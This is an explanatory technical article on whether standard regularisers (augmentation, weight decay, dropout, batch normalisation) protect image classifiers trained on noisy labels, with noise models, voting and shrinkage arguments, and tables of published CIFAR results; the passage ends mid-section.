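# Standard regularisers against label noise: data augmentation, weight decay, dropout and batch normalisation

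## Wrong labels, four regularisers, and what it means for them to help

An image classifier learns from a training set of pictures, each labelled with its class. Label noise means that some of those labels are wrong, such as a wolf labelled "dog", though the pictures themselves are unaffected. To measure the harm, researchers test the classifier on separate pictures whose labels they take to be correct, so reproducing the mistakes in the training data does not improve its score.

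Neural networks are vulnerable to this because they have so many adjustable parameters. A large network can fit every label in its training set, right or wrong, and then do badly on new pictures. This failure is called overfitting, and a regulariser is any change to training meant to reduce it. Data augmentation, weight decay, dropout and batch normalisation are four standard regularisers, which people use whether or not they suspect their labels. It is less clear whether the four also protect against wrong labels, and whether the protection fades as the share of wrong labels rises.

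Song, Kim and colleagues (2020) trace wrong labels to several sources in *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks*. Dataset builders often pay non-experts on sites such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk, or use the text around a web picture as its label. Some tasks are too hard for even specialists to label reliably, and attackers can flip labels on purpose. In the real-world noisy datasets that the survey lists, about 8% to 40% of labels are wrong. The lowest share is in ANIMAL-10N, 50,000 online pictures of ten easily confused animals. The highest is 40.2%, in the worst label sets of CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, two picture datasets labelled by Mechanical Turk workers. In Clothing1M, a million product pictures from shopping sites, 38.5% of labels are wrong.

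### Three models of how labels go wrong

In real data nobody knows exactly which labels are wrong, so most experiments start with a clean dataset and corrupt a chosen fraction of its labels. The usual datasets are CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and CIFAR-100, which has a hundred. Each contains 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, all 32 pixels square.

A transition matrix describes the corruption. It is a table T whose entry T_ij is the probability that an example of true class i carries label j. Every row sums to 1, and the diagonal holds the chance that a label is still correct. Here are two such matrices for the classes cat, dog and truck, in that order:

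$$T_{\text{sym}}=\begin{pmatrix}0.70&0.15&0.15\\0.15&0.70&0.15\\0.15&0.15&0.70\end{pmatrix}\qquad T_{\text{asym}}=\begin{pmatrix}0.70&0.30&0\\0.30&0.70&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The left matrix is symmetric noise: a wrong label is equally likely to be any other class, so a mislabelled cat is as often a "truck" as a "dog". The right one is asymmetric noise, where mistakes fall mostly on particular similar classes. Cats and dogs swap labels and trucks keep theirs. (Some papers write the matrix with rows and columns exchanged, among them Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*.)

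The standard asymmetric recipe for CIFAR-10 relabels trucks as automobiles, birds as airplanes and deer as horses, and swaps cats with dogs, each with a fixed probability, commonly 40%. Only five of the ten classes are affected, so "40% asymmetric noise" on CIFAR-10 leaves 20% of all labels wrong. *Derivative Manipulation for General Example Weighting* (2019) swaps labels between two of the five classes in each group of related CIFAR-100 classes, so its overall noise rate is also lower than the stated one. The asymmetric rate has a natural ceiling near 50%, because past that point a picture of a truck is more likely to be labelled "automobile" than "truck", and the network cannot learn from more data which label is right.

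Under both matrices, every cat has the same chance of being mislabelled. Under instance-dependent noise, that chance also depends on the picture, so a blurry cat is more likely to be labelled "dog" than a sharp one. Real labelling mistakes plausibly follow this pattern, and Song and colleagues cite a statistical test on Clothing1M that rejects the assumption that noise depends only on the class. This kind of noise is harder to simulate. For one dataset of handwritten characters, Toner and Storkey trained a weak linear classifier, with 28% accuracy, and replaced some of the labels with its predictions.

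### Two meanings of "80% noise"

Papers often use the same words for two versions of symmetric noise. In one, the experimenter picks 80% of the training labels and changes each to a different class. In the other, the experimenter picks 80% and redraws each from all the classes, including the correct one. With ten classes, a redraw gives the correct label one time in ten, so 8% of the training labels are redrawn correctly and 28% are correct in total, instead of 20%.

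*A Survey on Deep Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) calls the noise symm-exc when the draw excludes the true label and symm-inc when it includes it. With C classes, the chance of each particular wrong label is the stated rate divided by C−1 under symm-exc and by C under symm-inc (*Which Strategies Matter for Noisy Label Classification?*, 2020). If a share p of the labels is redrawn under symm-inc, the true noise rate is (C−1)p/C (Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère, *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks*, 2026). The table applies this conversion to the most common rates.

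| Stated rate | Correct labels if every flip changes the class | Correct labels after a redraw, 10 classes | Correct labels after a redraw, 100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 82% | 80.2% |
| 50% | 50% | 55% | 50.5% |
| 80% | 20% | 28% | 20.8% |
| 90% | 10% | 19% | 10.9% |

Whether corrupted labels are redrawn from all classes or always changed to a wrong one barely matters with a hundred classes, but it does with ten, and more so as the noise rate rises. At a stated 80%, the correct label is 3.5 times as common as any particular wrong one after a redraw (28% against 8%), but only 2.25 times as common when every flip changes the class (20% against about 8.9%). At a stated 90%, the task is hard but learnable with redrawing. When every flip changes the class at that rate, all ten labels are equally likely for every picture, so the labels carry no information and no training method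 could beat guessing.

Both conventions are in current use. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) changes the class at every flip, while *Mitigating Label Noise through Data Ambiguation* (2023) follows the redraw rule. *DivideMix* (2020), a method that treats examples with probably-wrong labels as unlabelled, also uses redrawing for its main results and reports the other version in an appendix. Toner and Storkey use both in one paper. They change the class at every flip for the CIFAR sets but allow the original label back for MNIST (handwritten digits) and FashionMNIST (clothing), so their 80% noise on MNIST means that 72% of the labels are wrong. *Derivative Manipulation for General Example Weighting* does not compare its numbers with redraw results, because the actual noise rates differ so much when there are few classes.

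### What the four techniques do

Data augmentation changes the pictures but not their labels. The usual method for small images, which *The Effect of Network Width on Stochastic Gradient Descent and Generalization* (2019) follows, is to pad the picture by 4 pixels on each side, take a random crop, and flip it at random. If the crop has the original size of 32 by 32, there are 81 possible positions and two orientations, so one picture has 162 variants and the network rarely sees the same input twice. A shifted or mirrored cat is still a cat, so its label can stay. If a cat is wrongly labelled "truck", all 162 variants carry that wrong label.

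Weight decay pulls the network's parameters, its weights, towards zero. It adds a penalty to the training loss in proportion to the squared length of the weight vector w. With learning rate α and decay strength λ, one step of gradient descent becomes

$$w \leftarrow (1-\alpha\lambda)\,w-\alpha\nabla L(w),$$

where ∇L is the gradient of the ordinary loss. The second term fits the data, and the first shrinks every weight a little whatever the data look like. With the settings in *DivideMix*, a decay of 0.0005 and an initial learning rate of 0.02, the factor is 0.99999 per step. That is tiny, but training runs for many thousands of steps, and momentum (carrying part of each update over into the next) strengthens the pull. A weight that the data do not keep pushing up drifts back down.

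Dropout switches off hidden units at random during training. In *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, 2012), a unit with output h passes m·h to the next layer, where m is 0 or 1 with equal probability and is drawn again each time the network sees a training example. At test time all units are active, about twice as many as in training, so their outgoing weights are halved to compensate. The aim is to stop units from relying on particular other units, because such reliance tends to work only on the training data. On CIFAR-10, dropout in the last hidden layer cut the test error from 16.6% to 15.6%.

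Batch normalisation rescales the signals inside the network. Training proceeds in mini-batches, small groups of examples, and for each signal x the method takes the mean μ and variance σ² over the current mini-batch and computes

$$\hat{x}=\frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}},\qquad y=\gamma\hat{x}+\beta.$$

Here ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and γ and β are a scale and a shift that the network learns along with its weights. At test time, fixed averages from the training data replace μ and σ². Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, included the scale and shift so that the network could undo the normalisation if that were optimal. The technique therefore does not reduce the network's capacity to fit wrong labels.

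Dropout was designed to reduce overfitting, and augmentation and weight decay serve the same purpose, whereas batch normalisation was designed to speed up training by allowing higher learning rates. Ioffe and Szegedy used it to match an existing image classifier's accuracy with 14 times fewer training steps. They also reported a regularising effect, which arises because the output for each example depends on the other examples in its mini-batch, and this adds some randomness. Faster fitting could help or hurt when some of the labels are wrong.

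The four regularisers apply the same crops, shrinkage, masking and rescaling whether or not a label is correct, so they can protect against wrong labels only indirectly, by making them harder to fit than correct ones. Regularisation does not always help on clean data either. Opperman, Bosman and Malan (2026), in *Regularisation in neural networks*, tested a range of regularisers on ten numerical and image datasets. Weight penalties helped only on the numerical datasets, batch normalisation helped only on the images, and in many cases regularisation did harm.

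### How training on noisy labels usually goes

When a network trains on noisy labels, its accuracy on correctly labelled test pictures typically rises to a peak and then falls, while its accuracy on the training set keeps rising. Correctly labelled cats have features in common, so they push the weights in roughly the same direction and the network learns the shared pattern early. A cat labelled "truck" has little in common with a frog labelled "truck", so the network has to memorise them, which means fitting each one's label without any pattern shared with other examples. This mostly happens later, and Song and colleagues cite experiments that show this order.

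Two numbers summarise the curve. Best accuracy is the test accuracy at the best epoch (one pass through the training set), and last accuracy is the test accuracy at the end of training, which *DivideMix* averages over the final ten epochs. *DivideMix* reports both for an 18-layer residual network trained with cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification. On CIFAR-10 with 20% of labels redrawn, the network peaks at 86.8% and ends at 82.7%. With 50% redrawn it falls from 79.4% to 57.9%, and with 80% redrawn from 62.9% to 26.1%. As the share of redrawn labels rises from 20% to 80%, best accuracy drops by 23.9 points and the gap between best and last accuracy grows from 4.1 points to 36.8.

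The obvious remedy for the fall is early stopping, which means checking the network on a held-out validation set after every epoch and keeping the version that does best. The validation labels should be correct. If they contain the same kinds of mistakes as the training labels, a network that has learned the mistakes may outscore one that has not. Toner and Storkey give the example of eight web-scraped pictures labelled as chihuahuas, four of which show muffins. A perfect classifier scores 50% on them, while one that labels everything a chihuahua would score 100%. But clean labels are expensive, which is usually why the training labels are noisy.

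Toner and Storkey then show that the requirement is less strict than it looks. For symmetric noise at a true rate r with c classes, a classifier's error on noisy labels is a straight-line function of its error on clean ones:

$$E_{\text{noisy}}=E_{\text{clean}}\left(1-\frac{c\,r}{c-1}\right)+r.$$

As long as r is below (c−1)/c, which is 90% for ten classes, the slope is positive and the network with the lowest noisy error also has the lowest clean error. However, networks differ less in noisy error than in clean error. With ten classes and 60% wrong labels, two networks with clean errors of 20% and 50% have noisy errors of about 67% and 77%. At 80% wrong labels, their noisy errors are about three points apart, and a small validation set may not show which network is better.

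Toner and Storkey prove that no other kind of noise has such a guarantee for every possible set of classifiers. In one of their tests, with 42% asymmetric noise, choosing the depth of a decision tree by noisy accuracy lowered clean accuracy by 18%. But for neural networks, stopping by noisy labels matched stopping by clean ones, within the spread of three runs, in 93% of the settings across ten noisy datasets and six loss functions. This holds only if the noise is class-preserving, meaning that the correct class remains the most likely label for every picture. The two ways of stopping gave different results as soon as the noise rate passed that limit.

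It is therefore safest to require clean validation labels, though noisy ones are often adequate. Published "best" accuracies are usually chosen with neither. *DivideMix* reports the highest test-set accuracy across all epochs, so its figure is best treated as an upper limit. Accuracy also doesn't always fall after its peak. Stopping early based on noisy labels beat training to the end in 75% of Toner and Storkey's settings. At noise rates around 5%, accuracy can even dip and then recover to a second, higher peak.

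### The survey's claim and two ways to read it

A common view is that the four techniques cope with some label noise but not with a lot of it. In their survey, Song and colleagues write that these methods "operate well on moderately noisy data" but do not improve test accuracy enough on their own, and that generalisation can be poor "when the noise is heavy". They give no noise rates for "moderately" and "heavy", and cite only one paper in support, on modelling the confusions of individual annotators.

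As an illustration, they also train a WideResNet-16-8, a 16-layer residual network eight times as wide as the basic design, on CIFAR-100 and plot its accuracy during training. They compare a run with 40% symmetric label noise and no regularisation, a run with the same noise and all four techniques, and a run with clean labels and all four techniques. With all four techniques, accuracy on noisy labels ends well below accuracy on clean labels. They call this gap significant but don't quantify it.

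This is thin evidence for the claim. It covers a single noise rate, so it cannot show whether protection fades as the rate rises. All four techniques are applied together, so some could be useless or harmful even if the combination helps. There is also no run with clean labels and no regularisation. The techniques raise accuracy on clean data too, at least on many datasets, so without that run we cannot tell how much of their benefit under noise is protection against wrong labels and how much is improvement they would have brought anyway.

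"Weaken" can also mean two things. The first is that a technique's gain over the baseline shrinks. The baseline is the same network trained with ordinary cross-entropy loss and without the technique, and the gain is the accuracy with the technique minus the accuracy without it, at the same noise rate. The second is that the gap to clean training grows. This gap is a recipe's accuracy when trained on correct labels minus its accuracy when trained on noisy labels. A technique can weaken in one sense while holding steady in the other.

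The results in *DivideMix* contain a clear case. One of the methods there is mixup, a relative of data augmentation that blends pairs of pictures and blends their labels in the same proportion. Because it alters labels it falls outside the label-preserving changes described above, but the comparison covers four noise rates with one network. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10, in per cent, with the gain in percentage points:

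| Labels redrawn | Baseline best / last | Mixup best / last | Gain in best accuracy | Gain in last accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 86.8 / 82.7 | 95.6 / 92.3 | 8.8 | 9.6 |
| 50% | 79.4 / 57.9 | 87.1 / 77.6 | 7.7 | 19.7 |
| 80% | 62.9 / 26.1 | 71.6 / 46.7 | 8.7 | 20.6 |
| 90% | 42.7 / 16.8 | 52.2 / 43.9 | 9.5 | 27.1 |

Mixup's gain is flat by best accuracy and almost triples by last accuracy between the lowest and highest noise rates. Its best accuracy falls from 95.6% to 52.2% over the same range. The accuracy of a fixed recipe on clean labels doesn't depend on the noise rate, so mixup's gap to clean training widens by 43.4 points. Someone could therefore cite this table as evidence that mixup fails at heavy noise or that it matters most there.

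The gap to clean training almost inevitably widens as more labels are wrong, because there is less to learn from, even for methods designed specifically for label noise. A shrinking gain is more informative, but every gain must eventually reach zero, because all methods are at chance when the labels carry no information. The question is whether the gain vanishes long before that point. The answer also depends on whether best or last accuracy is used, since a technique that merely delays memorisation can show a large gain in last accuracy and none in best.

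The size of the benefit also depends on the unit used to measure it. On CIFAR-100, mixup raises best accuracy by 5.8 points when 20% of labels are redrawn, by 10.6 and 10.9 points at the next two noise rates, and by 4.5 points at 90%. The gain at 90% is the smallest in points, but the baseline accuracy there is only 10.1%, so the relative improvement is about 45%, compared with 9% at the lowest rate.

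## What theory predicts as the noise rate rises

The majority margin mostly determines how fast the labels lose information as the noise rate rises. This margin is the probability of the correct label minus the probability of the most likely wrong one.

Take symmetric noise with c classes, where t is the share of labels that are actually wrong. An example carries its correct label with probability 1 − t and each of the c − 1 wrong labels with probability t/(c − 1). The margin is therefore

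$$m = 1-t-\frac{t}{c-1} = 1-\frac{c\,t}{c-1}.$$

With ten classes the margin is 0.78 at a noise rate of 20%, 0.44 at 50% and 0.11 at 80%, and it vanishes at 90%. Toner and Storkey's straight line relating noisy error to clean error has a slope equal to this margin. If the experimenter instead redraws a share p of the labels from all the classes, the margin is 1 − p. A stated noise rate of 80% then leaves a margin of 0.20 instead of 0.11.

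The same factor m also applies to some training losses. *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks* (Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry, 2017) studies losses whose sum over all possible labels is the same whatever the classifier predicts. For these, the average loss on noisy labels is a constant plus m times the average loss on clean ones, so the same classifier minimises both as long as m is positive. Mean absolute error has such a constant sum, but cross-entropy does not.

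With two classes the formula gives m = 1 − 2t, so the margin reaches zero at a noise rate of 50% and is negative beyond that limit. Pairwise noise, in which each class loses labels to just one other class, has the same margin and limit however many classes there are. At a 40% rate, the margin is 0.20 under pairwise noise and 0.56 under symmetric noise over ten classes.

All this assumes that each picture clearly belongs to one class. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, prove that in this case noise leaves the best classifier unchanged exactly when every class keeps its own label more often than it takes any other. If some pictures are ambiguous, they show that only symmetric noise leaves it unchanged on every dataset. Suppose a blurry picture is a cat with probability 55% and a dog with probability 45%, and that 20% of cats are relabelled "dog" while dogs keep their labels.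 The picture is then labelled "dog" 56% of the time, so its most likely label has changed from cat to dog at a noise rate far below 50%.

### Counting votes

A positive margin means only that enough data will reveal the right label. To see how much is enough, imagine n training pictures so alike that the network has to give them all the same answer, and suppose that it picks their most common label. Choose one wrong label as the rival. Each picture adds 1 to the correct label's lead with probability p₁, subtracts 1 with probability p₂, and otherwise leaves the lead alone. After n pictures the lead averages nm, with a standard deviation of √(n(p₁ + p₂ − m²)). The average lead equals one standard deviation when

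$$n=\frac{p_1+p_2-m^2}{m^2}.$$

A lead of two standard deviations takes four times as many pictures and puts the correct label ahead of that rival about 98% of the time. The numbers below are for ten classes and assume that every flip changes the class.

| Noise | Correct label | Likeliest wrong label | Margin | Pictures for a lead of one s.d. | Pictures for a lead of two s.d. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
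| 20% symmetric | 0.80 | 0.022 | 0.78 | 0.36 | 1.4 |
| 50% symmetric | 0.50 | 0.056 | 0.44 | 1.8 | 7 |
| 80% symmetric | 0.20 | 0.089 | 0.11 | 22 | 90 |
| 85% symmetric | 0.15 | 0.094 | 0.056 | 78 | 313 |
| 40% pairwise | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 24 | 96 |

The count rises about fivefold between 20% and 50% noise, and about sixtyfold between 20% and 80%. Pairwise noise at 40% is about as demanding as symmetric noise at 80%. (A third of a picture is a fiction, of course, and the approximation is crude when n is small.)

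The 90 pictures needed at 80% noise are few compared with CIFAR-10's 5,000 training pictures per class, so this much noise would hardly matter if all cats looked alike to the network. But cats vary in pose, breed and setting, and each kind needs enough labelled pictures of its own. At 50% noise, 5,000 pictures are enough for nearly 700 equally common kinds of cat, while at 80% they are enough for about 55. As noise rises, a network therefore loses the ability to recognise unusual cats long before ordinary ones.

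The factor of sixty depends on what counts as success. Zhu and colleagues prove that no method trained only on noisy labels can guarantee an error closer to the best possible than roughly 1/(m√n), where n is here the size of the whole training set. To hold that limit steady, n has to grow as 1/m², so 80% noise requires 49 times as many examples as 20%. Shah, Choudhury and colleagues (2019) found in *Sequential Mode Estimation with Oracle Queries* that the number of draws needed to identify the most common value of an unknown distribution scales as p₁/m², which gives a factor of only 12.

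These results differ mainly at low noise rates. Shah and colleagues' rule is for a method that doesn't know the noise rate and must work for every possible distribution. For a 1% chance of error, it requires an average of at least 5 labels at 20% noise and 60 at 80%, compared with 1.4 and 90 in the table. In all of the calculations, the number of labels needed grows as 1/m² near the limit.

Neural networks seem to follow this rule quite well. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) added α randomly labelled images for each correctly labelled one, which gives a margin of m = 1/(1 + α). A small convolutional network reached 91% accuracy on MNIST with 100 random labels per correct one, a margin of about 0.01. Reaching 90% required 2,000 clean labels when α was 10 and 10,000 when α was 50, a fivefold increase. If the total number of labels must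 grow as 1/m², the number of clean labels must grow as 1 + α, which predicts a 4.6-fold increase.

That design is a milder test than the usual one because adding random labels does not remove correct ones. In most label-noise experiments the training set has a fixed size, so a higher noise rate also means fewer correct labels. Rolnick and colleagues found that losing correct examples does more damage than gaining wrong ones. They also skewed the wrong labels towards particular classes, with 20 noisy labels per clean one. Accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise until the most common wrong label was almost as frequent as the correct one.

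### Shrinkage, the simplest model of weight decay

Weight decay can't add votes, but it can change how far the network trusts a small number of them. The simplest version of the problem is to estimate a single number θ from n observations, each equal to θ plus random noise of variance s². The plain estimate is the average of the observations. Adding a penalty of λ times the squared estimate to the sum of squared errors multiplies that average by n/(n + λ), which pulls it towards zero. The expected squared error becomes

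$$\frac{\lambda^2\theta^2+n s^2}{(n+\lambda)^2}.$$

The λ² term is the error from pulling the estimate away from the truth, and the other term is the error from the remaining noise. Their sum is smallest when λ = s²/θ², so the best penalty rises in proportion to the noise variance s². Here are the errors for θ = 1 and n = 10.

| Noise variance s² | No penalty | Best penalty (λ = s²) | Gain | Penalty fixed at λ = 1 |
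|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.091 | 0.009 | 0.091 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.91 | 9.1 | 8.3 |

An estimate of zero, which ignores the data, has an error of 1. The gain from the penalty grows a thousandfold down the table, while the penalised error approaches 1. On noiseless observations the unpenalised error would be zero, so the gap to clean training also grows, as it did for mixup's last accuracy on CIFAR-10.

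In the last column, a penalty tuned for light noise captures less than a fifth of the available gain at s² = 100. Too strong a penalty also does harm. At s² = 1, λ = 100 gives an error of 0.83, eight times the error without one. If an experiment keeps the strength of weight decay fixed while raising the noise rate, a weak effect may therefore come from the setting and not from the technique.

The example carries over to ridge regression, which fits a linear model with many weights and penalises the squared length of its weight vector. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) treats the behaviour of ridge regression under label noise as well-established theory. In the standard case, with d weights, noise variance σ² and uncorrelated inputs of variance 1, the best penalty is dσ²/‖θ‖², where ‖θ‖² is the squared length of the true weight vector. With one weight this is s²/θ² again. *Optimal L2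 Regularization in High-dimensional Continual Linear Regression* (2026) covers a linear model that learns tasks one after another. Without a penalty, the model collapses under label noise, but a well-chosen penalty works even with very large noise if there are enough tasks. The best penalty strength grows almost in proportion to the number of tasks, and too strong a penalty prevents learning.

Wrong class labels differ from noisy numbers, but the voting argument connects them by treating each vote as a noisy observation of the margin m, with variance p₁ + p₂ − m². The best penalty for estimating the margin is that variance divided by m². This equals the one-standard-deviation count in the voting table, which is 0.36 at 20% noise, 1.8 at 50% and 22 at 80%. In this toy model, the best penalty rises about sixtyfold as the noise rate goes from 20% to 80%.

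A classifier picks the class with the highest score, so shrinking all the scores by the same factor changes none of its decisions. Ridge regression can still help because it shrinks some weights more than others. If the features are uncorrelated, the penalty multiplies each fitted weight by D/(D + λ), where D is the sum of that feature's squared values over the training set. With λ = 10, a feature that 1,000 pictures share keeps 99% of its weight, and a quirk that occurs in one picture keeps 9%. A network has to rely on such quirks to memorise a wrong label, so the penalty reduces memorisation more than it reduces learning from shared features.

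In a parallel result for classification, Zhu and colleagues bound the excess error of the classifier that makes the fewest mistakes on the noisy labels. The bound is about (1/m)√(V/n), where V measures how flexible the family of classifiers is. Cutting V to a quarter halves the bound, and because of the factor 1/m, the reduction is seven times larger at 80% noise than at 20%. This holds only if the smaller family still contains the right classifier. For a large network, V is too big for the bound to be useful. In their experiments, a 50-layer residual network trained from scratch got steadily worse as symmetric noise rose, while the performance of a linear classifier on features that another network had already learned barely changed.

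### Why a regulariser cannot pick out the wrong labels

A penalty on quirks also penalises correct labels that depend on them. The reason is visible in the gradient, which Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, write for cross-entropy as

$$\nabla L=\frac1n\sum_i \nabla N_i\,(p_i-y_i).$$

Here p_i lists the probabilities the network gives each class for picture i, and y_i has a 1 for the labelled class and 0 elsewhere. ∇N_i describes how the network's outputs for that picture respond to its weights. The label affects the gradient only through p_i − y_i. Training moves the weights against the gradient, so it pushes each output up or down by y_i − p_i.

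At the start of training, a ten-class network gives every class a probability of 0.1. With 80% symmetric noise, about 20 of every 100 cat images are labelled "cat" and about 9 carry each wrong label. If all 100 images affect the weights in the same way, their total push is 20 − 10 = +10 towards "cat" and about −1 towards each other class. The difference is 100 times the margin, so the first steps go in the right direction at any noise rate below the limit, but they get weaker as the margin shrinks. Rolnick and colleagues describe this as a smaller effective batch size, because the pushes from random labels roughly cancel. In their experiments, larger batches made training more robust, and the best learning rate fell as the noise rose.

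The shared push disappears once the network's predictions for cats match the mix of labels that cats carry. At 20% noise, that means a probability of 0.80 for "cat" and 0.022 for "truck". The gap between label and prediction is then 0.20 for a correctly labelled cat and 0.98 for a cat labelled "truck". The remaining push mostly fits individual pictures, and each wrong label contributes almost five times as much to it as each correct one.

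At 80% noise the gaps are 0.80 and 0.91, so wrong labels hardly stand out. Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019), in *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*, observed this convergence in a 20-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10 with early stopping. When they randomised 30% of the labels, the losses on clean and corrupted examples were approximately separable, but at 50% they began to overlap.

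Liu and colleagues prove that this sequence occurs even in a linear classifier. Their data are two round clusters in a high-dimensional space, with nearly as many dimensions as examples. They redraw a share Δ of the labels at random from the two classes, and half of the redrawn labels are correct, so the true noise rate is Δ/2. If the clusters are tight enough, gradient descent first moves towards the correct separator, and accuracy improves even on the wrongly labelled examples. Meanwhile, the gradient terms from correct labels shrink and those from wrong labels grow. Eventually the classifier memorises every noisy label. The theorem covers any Δ below 1, and so any noise rate below 50%, but the permitted spread of the clusters depends on Δ.

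This formula treats a rare correct example the same as a mislabelled one. Suppose a hairless cat is labelled "cat" and the network gives that class a probability of 0.02. The gap between label and prediction is 0.98, the same as for an ordinary cat labelled "truck" when the network gives "truck" a probability of 0.02. The four regularisers treat both labels alike, so if they make it harder to fit the wrong one, the network also fails to learn some hairless cats.

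Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on the noise rate. Suppose 2% of all pictures are rare in this way. At 2% noise, there is about one wrong label for each correctly labelled rare picture, so blanket suppression is not worthwhile. At 20% noise there are about 12 wrong labels for each one, and at 80% about 200. This fits the shrinkage example, where the best penalty grows with the noise.

Liu and colleagues conclude that a method should keep the gradient from correct labels large and cancel the gradient from wrong ones. Their own method does this by using the network's earlier predictions as a guide to which labels to distrust, whereas the four standard regularisers have no such guide.

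### How far the weights must move

Even if the gradient doesn't distinguish wrong labels from other surprising ones, a regulariser can still exploit the fact that wrong labels often contradict the labels of similar inputs. Li and colleagues consider two inputs that lie within a small distance ε₀ of each other but have labels that differ by at least δ, such as two nearly identical cat photos, one of them labelled "truck". To fit both, a network has to turn a tiny difference in input into a large difference in output. For a network with one hidden layer and random initial weights, they prove that the weights must move a distance of at least about δ/ε₀ from where they started, so the minimum distance grows as the inputs get closer.

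Learning the true pattern moves the weights much less than fitting the wrong labels does. In the model, the inputs form K tight clusters, each belonging to one class. Early in training, gradient descent stays within a distance of order √K from the initial weights and predicts the correct class for every point, including training points with wrong labels. Stopping at that stage therefore keeps the network from fitting the wrong labels. In an experiment with 3,000 MNIST digits, networks had to move further from their initial weights to fit the training set when more of the labels were corrupt.

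However, the guarantee holds only if at most δ/8 of the labels in each cluster are wrong. The analysis codes classes as numbers between −1 and 1, so with ten evenly spaced classes δ is 2/9 and the limit is below 3%. With two classes it is 25%. Both limits are far below the voting limits of 90% and 50%, largely because the network in the proof fits numerical labels by squared error. Every wrong label therefore shifts the average, whereas in a vote wrong labels have no effect unless a wrong class wins. The theorem gives a good reason why memorisation is slow and difficult, but little indication of how much noise real classifiers can tolerate.

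The result supports weight decay indirectly. It suggests a penalty on the distance from the initial weights, and Li and colleagues define one as λ times the squared distance between current and initial weights. Ordinary weight decay penalises the distance from zero. In a wide network with large random initial weights, the initial weights are far from zero, so decay itself moves the weights away from where they started. The theorem also doesn't cover isolated pictures. A mislabelled cat picture may be easy to memorise if it has no close neighbours to conflict with its label.

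### Bounds for data augmentation

The arguments so far favour stronger regularisation at higher noise, but Zheng and Teng (2026) conclude in *Understanding Data Augmentation under Label Noise* that the risks of data augmentation may outweigh its benefits when labels are wrong.

They assume a convex loss that changes by at most σ for each unit of change in the prediction. Stochastic gradient descent trains the model for K steps, replacing each picture with a random transformation of it and keeping the label. The transformed pictures do not count as additional data. Let Δ_y be the average numerical distance between a noisy label and the true one, and let Δ_x be the average distance between a transformed picture and the original. Without augmentation, the trained model's loss on the noisy data exceeds the best possible loss on clean data by at most a quantity of order

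$$\frac{1}{\sqrt K}+t\,\sigma\Delta_y .$$

With augmentation, where the model's loss is now measured on the transformed pictures, the bound becomes

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt K}+\sigma\Delta_x+t\,\sigma\Delta_y .$$

The excess therefore stays below ε at noise rates up to ε/(σΔ_y) without augmentation, but only up to (ε − σΔ_x)/(σΔ_y) with it. For instance, if ε = σ = 1, Δ_y = 2 and Δ_x = 0.4, augmentation lowers the highest tolerable noise rate from 50% to 30%.

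These are upper bounds, so a looser one does not prove worse accuracy. One method may have a guaranteed error below 30% and an actual error of 20%, while another has a guarantee of 40% and an actual error of 10%. The quantity on the left is also a loss on noisy labels, which is not what matters in practice. At 80% noise, even a classifier that is right about every picture has a large excess, because it disagrees with 80% of the labels.

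The bound cannot show a benefit from augmentation, because augmentation only adds the term σΔ_x to it. It omits the usual reason to augment, which is to reduce overfitting to a limited training set. The added term does not depend on the noise rate t, so the bound gives no reason to expect augmentation's effect to change as t rises. By the same argument, random crops would also be harmful on clean data, where they are routinely used because they work.

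Two steps in the proof also fit neural networks poorly. It needs the loss to be convex in the weights, which is true of linear models but not of deep networks. It also bounds the change in loss by the change in the image, although the stated assumption concerns only the change in the prediction. A mirrored cat differs greatly from the original pixel by pixel, but a network trained on both should give them nearly the same prediction, in which case the transformation barely changes the loss.

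Zheng and Teng also look for conditions under which augmentation increases or reduces the damage from wrong labels. Their main condition for a reduction cannot be met, because when the model's outputs lie between 0 and v, it requires a difference that is never more than v to be at least 2v. Their condition for harm holds when transformations move pictures far compared with the distance a picture can move before its prediction changes. A crop so tight that it shows only the background would meet this condition, but it would also do harm with clean labels.

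The paper tries to explain earlier experiments rather than report new ones. In those experiments, augmentation substantially improved accuracy with 80% of labels wrong. The paper calls that noise rate highly challenging because successful learning generally needs a rate below 50%. That limit is right for two classes and for pairwise noise, but for symmetric noise over more classes the limit is higher, at 90% for ten classes.

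The voting argument gives a different prediction for augmentation. Suppose mirroring lets left-facing and right-facing cats of the same kind vote together, so that groups of 20 similar pictures become groups of 40. At 20% or 50% symmetric noise, 20 votes are already enough to identify the correct label, so merging the groups gains nothing. At 80%, the chance that the correct label gets more votes than a given wrong label rises from about 83% to 91%. At 89%, just short of the limit, it rises only from 54% to 56%. By this argument, the gain is small under light noise, largest under heavy noise, and fades only when the labels are close to useless. Mixup's gains in best accuracy on CIFAR-100 followed a similar pattern, rising at first and shrinking only at the highest noise rate.

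## Can a regularised network still memorise random labels?

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2017) tested how hard random labels are to fit by giving one to every picture in the training set. Nothing in the pictures then predicts the labels, so the majority margin is zero and a network can fit the training set only by memorising it.

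They trained four networks on CIFAR-10. Two are small versions of Inception and AlexNet, convolutional networks that look for the same local features all over a picture. The other two are multilayer perceptrons, built from fully connected layers of 512 units. Each network has between 1.2 and 1.7 million weights for 50,000 training pictures. The last column shows each network's accuracy on test pictures after training on the true labels without weight decay or augmentation.

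| Network | Training accuracy, random labels | Same, with weight decay | Test accuracy after training on true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 100% | 100% | 85.8% |
| AlexNet | 99.8% | failed to converge | 76.1% |
| Perceptron, 3 hidden layers | 100% | 100% | 52.4% |
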